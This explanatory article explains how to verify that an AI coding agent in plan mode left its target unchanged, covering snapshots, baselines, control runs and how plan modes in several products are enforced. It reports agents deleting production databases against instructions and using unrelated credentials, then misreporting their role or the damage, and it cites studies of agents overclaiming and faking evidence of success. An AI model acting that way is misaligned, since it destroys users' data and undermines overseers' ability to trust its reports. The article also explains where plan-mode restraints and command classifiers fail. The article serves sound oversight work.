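# Verifying That an AI Planning Agent Left Its Target Unchanged

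## What "left unchanged" means and what can show it

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model use tools, such as a file search or a shell command. The model reads a request, picks a tool, gets the result, and repeats this until it stops and writes an answer. Coding agents work on source code this way, and the same loop can drive a database client or a cloud provider's command line. Some of these products have a *plan mode*, in which the agent may explore and propose changes but should not make any. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode*, the documentation for an agent called CoCo Desktop, describes an agent mode with full shell access and the ability to run any SQL statement, and a plan mode in which the agent cannot write files and can run only read-only commands and queries.

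A good plan for migrating a database depends on what is in the real database, so the agent needs access to it, often before anyone has agreed to change anything. The reviewer also assumes that the plan describes the system as it stands. If the agent altered the system while planning, the reviewer is approving either a change that has already partly happened or a plan for a system that has since changed.

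### The claim to verify

The *target* is whatever someone asked the agent to inspect but not change, such as files, a database, an account, or a service. Its *state* is everything it holds at one moment, including file contents, file names and permissions, table rows, and the settings of cloud resources. A *mutation* is any change to that state, even one the agent later undoes.

To find out whether a large target has changed, a checker takes a *snapshot*, a record of the target's state at one moment, and later compares it with another. A snapshot can be a full copy or just a list of hashes. A *hash* is a short fixed-length value that a program computes from data. In practice it changes whenever the data changes, so equal hashes are very good evidence that two files have the same contents. But a hash covers only the data used to compute it, so changing a file's permissions doesn't change the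 hash of its contents. The *state diff* is the list of items added, removed or altered between two snapshots.

With these terms the claim reads as follows:

> Between times $t_0$ and $t_1$, nothing inside boundary $B$ changed because of the agent, apart from the listed expected differences.

The interval has to start before the agent's first action and end after its last, including anything done by background processes it left running. The *boundary* is the stated list of what counts as part of the target for the check. If the checker lists only the source files, the check doesn't cover the database next to them. An *expected difference* is a change that the checker lists in advance as not counting against the agent, such as a new timestamp in a log. A list written afterwards could excuse any change. The words "because of the agent" are included because other people and programs also write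 to live systems. For the same reason, a check needs a *baseline*, which is the state to compare against, and sometimes a *control run*, which is the same interval without the agent.

Snapshots alone cannot show whether the agent left the target unchanged. Let $S_B(t)$ be the state inside the boundary at time $t$, and let $M$ be the set of mutations inside the boundary that the agent caused between $t_0$ and $t_1$. The claim is that $M$ contains nothing outside the list of expected differences. A snapshot comparison tests whether $S_B(t_0) = S_B(t_1)$, ignoring the expected differences. The snapshots can match even if the claim is false, because one mutation can undo another, and they can differ even if it is true, because someone else can write to the target.

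### Three claims that sound alike

A small web shop, for example, has a directory with three files: `app.py`, `config.yaml` and `orders.db` (the order database). The shop's server runs on the same machine, and an outside company handles payments. The owner asks an agent to plan a change in how the shop takes payments and to alter nothing. The boundary is the directory, and the owner hashes the three files before and after the agent runs and expects no differences. "The agent wrote nothing" means here that no process the agent started wrote to those files.

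| What happened in between | No file differs | The agent wrote nothing | The agent had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent only read files | True | True | True |
| The agent switched on a debug setting in `config.yaml`, tried something, and put the old line back | True | False | False |
| The agent only read files; a customer placed an order, and the server saved it in `orders.db` | False | True | True |
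| The agent sent a test order to the running shop, and the server saved it in `orders.db` | False | True | False |
| The agent used a key from `config.yaml` to change a setting at the payment company | True | True | False |

The edit to `config.yaml` is a *transient change* because the agent made and reversed it between two snapshots, leaving the state diff empty. The edit may still have mattered, because the server could have loaded the debug setting before the agent reversed it. The customer's order and the agent's test order pose a different problem. In either case, the owner sees only that `orders.db` has a new hash, which doesn't show who caused the new row.

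None of the three columns exactly matches the claim the owner wants to verify. The debug setting and the test order make that claim false. It remains true despite the customer's order and the change at the payment company, which is an *external effect*, a consequence outside the boundary. An owner who cares about the payment account, as most would, has to include it in the boundary, and three file hashes then no longer cover the whole target.

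### Four kinds of evidence

One way to support the claim is to show that the agent could not write to the target, either because it had only read permission or because it ran in a *sandbox*, where the operating system or a virtual machine limits what a process can reach.

Snapshots give evidence of a different sort: the states before and after match, apart from the expected differences.

A checker can also examine a log of what happened in the interval. If the operating system, database or cloud provider logged every operation of the relevant type, and the log contains no write by the agent, it supports the claim even on a busy system where the snapshots differ.

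Finally, the checker can run the work in a disposable copy of the target and see whether the copy changes. The run may be a *replay*, which repeats a recorded session, or its commands, from the same starting state.

In the web shop example, none of these methods covers every change. The hashes match despite the debug edit. A log of file writes records that edit but not the change to the payment setting, which was sent over the network. Read-only file permissions would have blocked the debug edit but not the test order or the payment change. A rerun in a copy is evidence about the original session only to the extent that both did the same things, and a copy without the running server could not have reproduced the test order.

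### Why the agent's own report does not count

An agent often ends an inspection by reporting that it made no changes. The report may well be true, but it comes from the system whose behaviour is in question, so it is a claim to test rather than independent evidence.

The best-known example is from July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was building an app with the agent of Replit, a service that writes software from plain-language requests. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", wiping data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The freeze was an instruction, and the agent still had the access it needed to break it. In its own account, SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters and concedes that the team had never thought its preview and development work would share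 a database with the live app.

According to 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*, the agent told Lemkin in one message that the database appeared empty and suggested that something had cleared it since his last login. In another, it admitted that it had relied on a software tool's "No changes detected" message and run a database command without permission. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. In a post of 19 July, quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin wrote that this was wrong and that the rollback had worked. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quoted, listed database changes among the things a rollback covers.

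So the agent first left out its own part in the damage and then overstated the damage. A user who believed it would have looked for another cause and given up on data that still existed. The agent could have made both errors without intending to deceive. SaaStr notes that it had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollback, and an agent without that information can still give a confident false answer.

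Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised to separate development and production databases and to add a planning-only mode. SaaStr welcomed the mode but doubted it would enforce a freeze.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 work reports from real sessions between developers and agents against the session records. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37.24%). That figure covers false or unsupported claims of every kind, so it is not the rate at which agents wrongly deny having changed something. In a separate set of 339 claims, which users had objected to and agents had then conceded, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. Only 13 (3.8%) misreported which actions the agent had taken, when it took them, or what they had changed.

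*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on file-review jobs and compared each final response with the log of tool calls. A file counted as touched if a single line unique to it appeared anywhere in the tool output. Even by this lenient test, the agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the response either claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap. The prompts applied no pressure to hide anything, and the files fit within each model's context window. The experiment did not measure whether agents falsely deny writing to files, but it shows that final responses often don't match the log in the kind of job a planning agent does.

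Agents also misreport whether they changed the state, though in most documented cases they claim a change they did not make. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares agents' claims of completion with the actual state of the test environment. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, false claims of completion made up 75.8% of the failures among agent designs that explicitly signal completion. Some of those agents had only read the state before announcing that the job was done. On a second benchmark, the rate was 44–52% where the agent alone controlled the environment and 3% where an independent process could verify its actions.

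*Failure as a Process* (2026) found that in 26% of failed runs by command-line coding agents, the agent claimed success and backed the claim with fake evidence. This matters more for designing a check than any of the rates above. Matching hashes pasted into the agent's closing message are therefore part of its report. They become evidence when someone else computes them, using a program the agent could not alter and data it did not select.

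An agent's report still has some use as a list of claims to check. Yang and colleagues built a detector that checks each claim in a report against the earlier tool records. It caught 86.98% of the unfaithful claims, while the same model caught 59.71% when given only a one-line request to find them.

### PocketOS: a deletion far from the working directory

On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company whose software runs car rental businesses. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the founder, Crane, describes the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, working on a routine task in the staging environment, the rehearsal version of the live system. The agent was not in a planning mode, so the incident does not test whether such a mode prevents changes. The post mentions Cursor's Plan Mode only in a passage on the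 vendor's safety marketing and past failures.

By Crane's account, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. It searched for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and sent a single request that deleted the volume in nine seconds. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could delete anything. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token gave access to the whole account. He adds that Railway's dashboard delayed such deletions for 48 hours, while the interface the agent used carried them out immediately.

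When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote what Crane calls a confession, saying it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Railway's account corroborates the deletion request, but nothing corroborates the guess. The agent's claim to have guessed therefore has the same evidential weight as any other statement in an agent's report.

When Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, his newest recoverable backup was three months old and Railway could not tell him whether it could recover newer data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported for ABC News that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete. Retellings that omit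 the restoration overstate the loss. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the interface the agent used.

Suppose PocketOS had hashed every file in the agent's working directory before and after the task. The hashes could have matched, because the request that destroyed the database went to a remote service and didn't need to alter a local file. A check of the Railway account would have found the missing volume but could have been wrong about the backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made them look unavailable in the dashboard while Railway still held off-site copies, so a snapshot taken through the dashboard would have recorded them as gone.

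## Choosing the boundary, the baseline and the expected differences

Hashing the files in the working directory could have missed the PocketOS deletion because the database was stored elsewhere. A checker who did not record the state of the hosting account before the run has nothing to compare it with afterwards. Before the agent starts, the checker therefore has to decide what to record, what to compare it with and which differences to accept, and should keep those decisions in a file the agent cannot edit.

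### Listing the boundary

Suppose the web shop has grown. Its code is now in a Git repository, which records successive versions of the project's files, and its orders are on a database server. The owner asks an agent to plan an upgrade of the payment library. The agent runs on the owner's laptop with the owner's permissions, so it can reach much more than the code. A reasonable boundary has six parts.

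| Part | What to record | What leaving it out could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Source tree | Path, permissions and content hash of every file | An edited or added source file |
| Files Git ignores, such as passwords in `.env` and installed libraries | The same | An upgraded library that changes how the shop behaves although its source code is the same |
| Home directory | Shell start-up files, credentials, tool settings | A new start-up line that runs in every later session |
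| Temporary files | Files in the temporary directories, and running processes | A copy of customer data, or a script still running |
| Database | Table definitions, rows, users and permissions | A test order, or a dropped index |
| Remote accounts | Settings and resources at the payment company and the hosting provider | A deleted storage volume, or a changed payment setting |

Git's ordinary status report omits ignored files and gives only the names of untracked files, which Git has noticed but does not yet manage. In one session from *PersonaCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark that evaluates coding agents in interactive sessions, the first snapshot listed a user's notes file as untracked and reserved but left out its contents, hash, size and permissions. The final observation included the hash, size and permissions, but there were no earlier values to compare them with. The session's write-up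 lists this as an unresolved gap in the evidence, although it also reports that no action in the session touched the file.

A boundary around only the file named in a request can also be too small. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, studied a related problem, in which a reviewer approves one file and the run that follows also reads others. In the history of 20 public repositories, 542 commits (saved versions) changed a file the run reads, and 296 of those (54.6%) left the approved file unchanged. Hossen chose repositories in which the approved file refers to other files, so the rate does not apply to software in general. In one repository, an edit to a separate configuration file lowered the number of human approvals needed for a high-risk change from 1 to 0. The approved file's hash stayed the same, so a check of that file alone would have missed this change.

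Listing the files was harder than hashing them. Hossen audited 30 draft lists by hand, found only 8 that needed no correction, and could not complete another 7. Two coding agents, Codex CLI and Claude Code, computed the combined hash correctly in 61 of 62 records but listed up to five different sets of files for the same task. Two of their records for a cloud deployment left out every file that defined the cloud resources, and nothing in those records distinguished them from the good ones. An agent can therefore suggest a boundary, but the checker needs a verifiable source, such as the deployment tool's own record of the files it reads.

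A simpler option for an inspection is to record everything below a directory, including any new files. An oversized list is a problem in Hossen's setting, where every unrelated edit cancels the approval, but in a no-change check it only adds differences to explain.

Hossen's check covers only files in the repository and leaves cloud state, package registries and secrets to other controls. For remote accounts, the checker should start from the credentials the agent can reach rather than from the task, as the stray token at PocketOS showed. The checker should look up what each credential permits, then either add the account it gives access to to the boundary or take the credential away. If a provider offers no way to read an account's state, the boundary should list the account as not covered.

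### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is the state just before the agent starts. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of boundary violations by coding agents, uses it for file changes. A run counts as a violation if, compared with the original repository, the agent has created, altered or deleted a file without being asked to. This baseline works when only the agent writes to the target. On the shop's live server, every customer order placed during the run would be counted as a change made by the agent.

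A control run separates the agent's changes from those that would have happened anyway. The checker makes two copies from the same snapshot, runs the agent in one, leaves the other alone for the same length of time, and compares the results. If the system can't be copied, the checker can watch the live system without the agent running, for an equal interval at a similar time of day. This is weaker evidence because the workload will not be the same.

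The checker also has to define "without the agent" in advance. If the agent product is open but idle in the control copy, the settings and session files it writes on starting will appear in both copies and won't show up as differences. If the product isn't running there, those files will look like changes the agent made. Either choice can be reasonable.

Researchers on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, have studied the same choice. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted agents to finish a task without needless disruption. At each step the agent receives

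$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $d$ measures how far the actual state $s_{t+1}$ is from a baseline state $s'_{t+1}$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. They tested three baselines, with several versions of $d$, in small grid worlds.

The *starting-state baseline* sets $s'_t$ to the state at the beginning. In one grid world, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish to a customer, who eats it. The agent only has to reach a goal square, which it can do just as quickly without touching the dish. But the starting state can't be reached once the customer has eaten the sushi, so the penalty gives the agent a reason to take the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. Agents with this baseline interfered under both of the measures that account for the size of a disruption, and they scored 0 on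 a scale where 1 is the best possible. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing from the start. Using this baseline removed the interference but caused a different problem. In a second grid world, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that will break it. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Under five of the eight versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. The paper's term for this is *offsetting*.

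The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. It penalises each change once, when it happens, so the agent gains nothing by undoing a rescue later. All eight versions did well on the vase task. Comparing the actual state directly with this baseline would still miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is intact at that step, and by the time it breaks, the baseline includes the breakage. Krakovna and colleagues therefore project both states forward, with the agent doing nothing, and compare what follows.

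If the baseline is doing nothing, the penalty also leaves out any damage that would have happened anyway. For example, an agent driving a car on a winding road would crash if it did nothing. The crash would spill any coffee in the car, so the penalty would not count coffee the agent spills while driving.

These were toy environments, and the program had a perfect model for computing what inaction would have led to. A checker has no such model of a real server, which is why a control run is necessary. A one-off check also gives the agent no reward to pursue. The incentives matter only if someone trains or grades agents on the result, but the blind spots remain in any case:

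- An agent that stops a scheduled backup leaves the system looking more like its starting state. Only a comparison with a control run will show that a backup is missing.
- Offsetting needs a task that rewards some change, so a pure inspection gives little occasion for it. But a control run doesn't reveal transient changes either.
- If a scheduled job deletes old logs during the interval anyway, the control run will also excuse an agent that deletes them ten minutes earlier.

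The practical counterpart of the stepwise baseline is a snapshot before and after every action. One experiment in *Before the First Edit?* (2026) hashed files before and after each of seven actions in a disposable repository. It caught a command that changed a file but ended with an error code, which checking only successful commands would have missed. Another action created a test file outside the set of source files declared for the check, a small case of the boundary problem. Such snapshots narrow down which action made a change. But they compare with the state just before the action, not with what would have happened without it, so a write by another program during the action is still attributed to the agent. If the agent starts a background job in one step and the job writes several steps later, the change will be attributed to the wrong action.

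### Writing the expected differences

Some differences carry no information. A program may save the same settings with the fields in another order, or update a timestamp on every save. To stop these from filling the state diff, the checker converts both snapshots to a *standard form* before comparing them. Here is one customer record before and after a run, in JSON, a common text format for named fields:

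```
before:         {"plan": "basic", "id": 7, "updated_at": "14:02"}
after:          {"id": 7, "updated_at": "14:19", "plan": "basic"}
standard form:  {"id": 7, "plan": "basic"}
```

Sorting the field names and dropping the timestamp gives both the same text, and therefore the same hash. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) applies a strict version of the rule to tests on workplace software. A change fails the run unless the task calls for it or it affects only fields on an ignore list, such as `updated_at`.

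Every exclusion prevents the checker from detecting some changes. In the example, something saved the customer record again at 14:19 without altering the plan, and the timestamp was the only trace of that save in the record. The save could have sent the customer an email. Sorting field names is usually safe in JSON, but sorting lists often isn't, because their order can matter. For example, a firewall that applies the first matching rule can behave differently if someone reorders its rules. A comparison that ignores spaces will miss a changed indent in Python, where indentation determines which lines belong to a loop. If the checker excludes a whole log directory, an agent could leave a script there unnoticed.

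The remedy is to make each exclusion as narrow as it can be and, where possible, attach a condition. For example, a log that should only grow can still be checked. The checker records the log's length and hash at the start of the run, and at the end it hashes the same number of bytes from the beginning of the file. If the hashes match, the old entries are intact and only the new ones need reading. Keeping the raw snapshots and applying the standard form only when comparing them lets anyone who doubts an exclusion repeat the comparison without it.

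*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* has two exclusions that suit a benchmark better than a no-change check. It doesn't count temporary files that the agent removed before finishing. When code the agent ran altered non-code files, such as text files, reviewers inspected those cases by hand to decide whether the agent had meant to alter them. Intent is relevant to whether an agent misbehaved, but if a program the agent ran changed a file, the agent still caused the change.

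### Forty differences after a run

Suppose the owner now runs the agent for 20 minutes on one copy of the shop and leaves an identical copy alone for the same time. A small program sends both copies random test traffic in place of customers. Let $D_A$ be the set of differences from the starting snapshot on the agent's copy, and $D_C$ the set on the control copy. $D_A$ has 40 items, and 37 of them are also in $D_C$, mostly logs, session records and caches. Three are left to explain:

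- a compiled Python file next to `app.py`
- new permissions on `config.yaml`, which every user of the machine can now read
- a second access log, `access.log.1`

Python often writes a compiled file when one program loads another, so the agent probably ran some of the shop's code. The compiled file is a minor mutation. The owner can add such files to the list for the next inspection, but not for this one. The shop's normal activity doesn't explain the change in permissions, so the owner needs a log of the agent's commands. The server starts a new access log when the old one reaches a fixed size. Traffic may have been heavier on the agent's copy, or the agent's own requests may have filled the log.

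One control run isn't enough to answer that last question. Suppose the server has 30 kinds of rare background event, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of occurring in any 20-minute interval. Even if the agent did nothing, its copy will show on average $30 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 2.7$ differences that the control copy lacks, so three unexplained differences would be an ordinary result.

More control runs help, but slowly. The chance that such an event is absent from all $n$ control runs is $0.9^n$, which is still 35% after ten runs and takes 29 runs to fall below 5%. Finding out directly what wrote the file is often quicker.

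For the 37 shared differences, the owner has to compare what changed inside each item, or at least test a condition on it. If the owner matched them by file name alone, an entry that the agent added to a log would pass because the same log also changed on the control copy. The owner should also look for items in $D_C$ that are missing from $D_A$, since a list of changes on the agent's copy would not include them. For example, if the control copy has a 38th difference, a new backup file, then something prevented or delayed the backup on the agent's copy.

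### Write blockers and drives that change themselves

Digital forensics, the examination of computers for evidence, depends on a similar claim. An examiner may have to show in court that a seized drive holds what it held on the day of the seizure. The examiner usually connects the drive through a *write blocker*, which lets read commands through and stops write commands, then copies the whole drive into a file called an *image* and hashes both. Anyone can later hash the image again and compare the result with the original hash. The procedure combines prevention with a comparison against the starting state, and it allows no expected differences.

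This procedure may not be reliable for solid-state drives. Flash memory can only be erased a whole block at a time, and a block must be erased before any part of it can be reused, so a controller inside the drive moves data and clears old blocks. This is called *garbage collection*. The operating system can also send a TRIM command, which marks deleted data as no longer needed. The controller moves and clears data whenever the drive has power, and a write blocker can't stop it because the blocker sits outside the drive.

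In *Solid State Drives*, Bell and Boddington (2010) reported that their solid-state drive permanently wiped its contents within minutes of a quick format, which normally leaves most of the old data recoverable on a magnetic disk. It did so even when they moved the drive to a write blocker after the format, so no new command from the computer could have caused the wiping. They suggested that the drive's controller was reading the file system's map of free space to decide what to erase.

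Later work supports only part of this. Bonetti, Viglione and colleagues (2014), in *Black-box forensic and antiforensic characteristics of solid-state drives*, could not reproduce the result with the same drive model, firmware, operating system and scripts, even with the original authors' help. They also tested three drives from other product lines on a system without TRIM, using a procedure that allows up to 16 hours, and saw no erasure. With TRIM on, the outcome varied. Under Windows 7, one Samsung drive appeared empty ten seconds after a quick format, but the data may still have been there, because a controller can return zeros for blocks that it has marked but not yet erased.

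In *Solid State Drive Forensics* (2019), Vieyra, Scanlon and Le-Khac did what amounts to a control run. They filled 12 new drives in four stages, deleting some data at each stage, and imaged every drive immediately, after an hour idle and after eight more hours idle. This produced 144 images, and for every drive the three hashes from each stage matched. They concluded that hashing still works for what the drive presents to the operating system, although the data behind the controller may have been changing. The test could have missed early erasure, because Bonetti and colleagues found that TRIM took effect within 1 to 10 seconds, so a drive could have finished erasing before the first image. *SSD Forensic* (2023) still names TRIM and garbage collection as the two processes that can destroy evidence on these drives. The experiments give good support for erasure after TRIM, but they disagree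 about erasure without it. Bonetti and colleagues saw none, while Vieyra and colleagues found that some deleted data became unrecoverable even with TRIM switched off, though less than with it on. This loss happened as they added and deleted data, not while the drives sat idle. They inferred that all the manufacturers' drives clear free space with or without TRIM.

Someone checking an agent should hash files rather than the raw disk. A raw hash can change even when every current file is the same, because the drive may have cleared the space of a file deleted earlier. But file hashes don't cover deleted data that was still recoverable, which an agent can overwrite by creating and removing a temporary file. An owner who cares about that data has to include it in the boundary.

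Phone examiners no longer expect to leave the original unchanged. Vieyra and colleagues explain that a phone's memory changes whenever the phone has power, and that most extraction tools need it running. Examiners keep the changes small, extract an image and hash the image. The hash can show that the image has not changed since then, but not what the extraction changed on the phone.

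## Preventing writes on the agent's machine

Most restraints on coding agents are less complete than a forensic write blocker. Some products only instruct the model not to write. Others check its actions before carrying them out, or have the operating system block writes. A restraint that made writing impossible would be stronger evidence than matching snapshots, because it would also rule out changes that were made and then undone.

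The table lists the common restraints, starting with the one that depends most on the model. The *agent program* is the ordinary software that receives the model's requests and carries them out.

| Restraint | What enforces it | How a write can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction in the prompt | Nothing outside the model | The model ignores the instruction or loses track of it |
| Withheld tools | The agent program | Another tool, usually the shell, can also write |
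| A list of commands treated as read-only | The agent program, which examines the text of the command | A command on the list writes something |
| A second model that reviews commands | That model's judgement | The reviewing model approves a command that writes |
| An operating-system sandbox | The kernel, the core of the operating system | A process runs outside the sandbox, or a path inside it is writable |

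Products combine these restraints in different ways, and the label "plan mode" doesn't tell a user which of them are active.

### Instructions in the prompt

In December 2025 the programmer Armin Ronacher examined the plan mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025) reports that entering the mode added a short text to the prompt forbidding any change except to the plan file, and that the program repeated reminders during the session. The tools for writing files were still available, although Ronacher had assumed that the mode made the tools read-only, and the model seemed to write its plan with the ordinary edit tool. As far as he could tell, there was no other enforcement.

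He normally runs Claude Code with all permissions granted, which may have affected what he found. A session like that doesn't ask before editing a file in any mode, so his account doesn't show that users with ordinary permissions were unprotected. He recalls that an early version of plan mode constantly asked him for approval.

Users of Cursor, the code editor in the PocketOS incident, have reported that its agent edited files in plan mode. In *Plan mode allows editing files still*, a forum thread about a version from December 2025, a user says the agent changed several files and nearly finished the task before anyone had approved a plan. Cursor's staff called this a serious issue, attributed it to particular models, and recommended switching to others.

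*Plan mode triggers code changes*, a thread about a version from February 2026, describes the same problem with a different model. This time the staff replied that they had seen similar reports across models and setups. They suggested wording each request clearly as a change to the plan and starting a new chat, because a model is more likely to stop following the restriction in a long one. The user tried both without success. The staff then acknowledged that plan mode was not reliably read-only, especially in long conversations, and said they had no date for a fix.

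Forum threads show that an agent can edit source files while plan mode is on and the user is relying on it, though they can't show how often this happens. A log entry that the session was in plan mode is therefore weak evidence that the agent changed nothing, unless the checker knows what enforced the mode in that version.

Cursor has since narrowed what the mode can edit. In *Better access management when agent in different mode*, Arya_Bhatt reported persuading the agent to write files in plan mode and asked for system-level limits. The reply was that plan mode should now edit only Markdown files, a plain-text format common for documentation. This protects `app.py`, but Markdown files can also contain instructions for an agent. GitHub's Copilot CLI agent, for example, reads standing instructions from a Markdown file in the repository, according to GitHub's guide to the product. An edit to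 a file like that would affect every later session.

### Withheld tools

A model can use only the tools that the agent program offers it. In Claude Code, a rule that denies a tool by name removes the tool from the model's context. A narrower rule, such as one against commands that start with `rm`, leaves the tool available but blocks matching requests. Anthropic states that the program, not the model, enforces these rules, so a long conversation or persuasive text can't loosen them.

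Withholding the edit tools achieves little if the agent still has a shell, because shell commands can write files. According to xAI's *Plan Mode*, a documentation page updated in July 2026, xAI's agent program rejects every edit except to the plan file until the user approves the plan, even if the user has switched on automatic approval. But the block doesn't apply to shell commands or to *subagents*, which are further agents that the main one starts for parts of a job. Both remain subject to the session's permission settings, but if those settings approve everything automatically, nobody will see a request before a write happens.

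Copilot CLI has changed in the same direction. When GitHub (2026) introduced its plan mode in January, it promised a structured plan before Copilot wrote any code. Release notes from the middle of the year, reproduced in NewReleases' *npm @github/copilot 1.0.71-2*, describe a new hard block on built-in tools that would modify the workspace. According to these notes, the agent "can no longer" edit files or run commands that change them while planning, which implies that earlier versions could. The block doesn't cover external tools, including those connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving agents access to outside services. Version 1.0.74, described in NewReleases' *npm @github/copilot 1.0.74* (2026), then let the agent write planning files in its session folder and kept the block on "clear file mutations" elsewhere, which may not cover a test command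 that happens to write a cache.

An agent with neither edit tools nor a shell is easier to assess. Microsoft's *What is GitHub Copilot plan mode* describes one in Visual Studio Code, called Ask, that can read the workspace but never writes or executes anything. So it can't run the tests or start the program, but many inspections don't need that.

Even a plan mode that works correctly writes some files. Claude Code saves the plan in a folder of its own, and Copilot CLI keeps the plan, a full session history and other records in the user's home directory. If the boundary includes the home directory, the checker has to list these files as expected differences.

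### Why a command's name does not settle whether it writes

Agents need the shell for much of their exploring, and asking the user to approve every `ls` would be tiresome. Agent programs therefore keep a list of commands they treat as read-only. The list in Claude Code includes `ls`, `cat`, `grep`, `find`, `diff` and the read-only forms of `git`. These commands run without a permission prompt in every mode, with some exceptions.

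The exceptions are necessary because many commands that normally read can also write:

| Command | Usual purpose | What it can write |
|---|---|---|
| `git status` | Shows which files have changed | A refreshed index inside `.git` |
| `pytest` | Runs a project's Python tests | Cache directories, and anything the tests themselves write |
| `find` | Searches for files | It can delete files or run other programs if the command includes such an action |
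| `sort` | Prints lines in order | A file, if the command names one for the output |
| `ls > out.txt` | Lists a directory | `out.txt`, because the shell redirects the list into it |

Running `git status` can modify Git's index, a file that records the size, modification time and content hash of each tracked file. Suppose the web shop's owner saved `app.py` in an editor without changing anything, which gave the file a new modification time. When the agent runs `git status`, Git reads the file because its time differs from the one in the index, finds the same contents and stores the new time so that it doesn't have to read the file again next time. This changes the hash of `.git/index`, although every source file is the same as before. The command `git --no-optional-locks status` gives the same report without saving the refreshed index.

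Tests are less predictable because their effects depend on the project. `npm test` runs whatever test script the project's settings specify, and that script might fill a database or send an email. Even `cat` can cause a small write, since some systems record when a program last read each file.

Claude Code deals with part of this by analysing the command. It splits a compound command at separators such as `&&`, requires every part to qualify, and checks the file a redirect would write to. In its manual mode, it asks the user about a `find` command that deletes files or runs programs, and about any command it can't fully parse. It also asks before `git` runs in a directory the command has just switched to, because a repository can contain hooks, scripts that Git runs automatically.

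This analysis still relies on the text of the command. Anthropic warns that a rule against a command covers the way the model usually writes it and isn't a security boundary around the program. It recommends a sandbox for restrictions that don't depend on the text. A list of read-only commands reduces the number of prompts, but it shows only that the commands were of a kind that usually reads, not that nothing changed.

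### Labels that a tool's author declares

Tools connected through MCP have no command text to analyse. The agent program receives a name, a description and the arguments, while the code runs elsewhere. The standard therefore lets the tool's author add labels, including a read-only hint and a destructive hint, but these labels don't stop the tool from writing.

Agent programs use the labels differently. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as it stood in May 2026, the coding agent Codex always asks for approval to call a tool labeled destructive, even if the tool is also labeled read-only. An agent runtime that Docker documents classes calls to tools labeled read-only as safe, along with listed commands such as `git status`. The session's safety mode then determines how the runtime handles each class.

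If an author wrongly labels a tool as read-only, the agent may make a change that nobody reviewed, whereas wrongly labeling it as destructive only gives the user an unnecessary prompt to answer. An honest author could reasonably call a search tool read-only because it leaves customer records alone, even if it saves every query in a log. Whether that log entry counts as a mutation depends on the checker's boundary, which the author has never seen.

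For a no-change check, the simplest approach is to disconnect every external tool the inspection doesn't need. The checker should assume that each remaining tool can write unless the account it uses has only read access, as with a read-only database role.

### A second model as reviewer, and Claude Code's plan mode today

Some products send the agent's commands to a second model before running them. In Claude Code's *auto mode*, a model that Anthropic calls the classifier reviews actions in place of the user. By November 2026, plan mode also used the classifier.

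According to Anthropic, Claude Code in plan mode reads files, runs shell commands to explore and writes a plan. The program blocks edits until the user approves the plan, except in interactive terminal sessions where *bypass permissions* are available. This is a mode that switches off permission prompts and safety checks. Shell commands get one of three treatments, and the first row that fits the session applies:

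| Session | Treatment of shell commands during planning |
|---|---|
| Interactive terminal session with bypass permissions available | They run without review by the classifier and without a prompt, apart from a few exceptions |
| Auto mode is available and its use during planning is switched on, as it is by default | The classifier reviews them; approved commands run and the program blocks the rest |
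| Auto mode is not available, or its use during planning is switched off | Commands outside the read-only list wait for the user's approval |

In the first row, "available" includes sessions where bypass permissions are off but the user can switch to them later. One startup option creates such a session, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a September 2026 version of the same documentation, confirms that it counts. A user can therefore start in plan mode, never turn on the bypass, and still have no block on edits. In that session, the instruction to the model is the main thing preventing changes, much as Ronacher described in 2025. In other sessions, the program now does more to prevent changes than he found.

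Most sessions fall under the second row, because auto mode is available by default on every subscription plan with a supported model. Whether a command changes the target then depends on the classifier's judgement. Claude Code leaves the results of tool calls out of its own requests to the classifier, so hostile text in a file can't reach the classifier directly.

But the classifier's rules for auto mode sort actions by how dangerous they are. By default, the classifier blocks production deployments, mass deletion in cloud storage and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. It allows local file operations in the working directory and installing libraries that the project already lists. Either of those could change the web shop's directory, so the classifier's approval isn't evidence that a command only reads.

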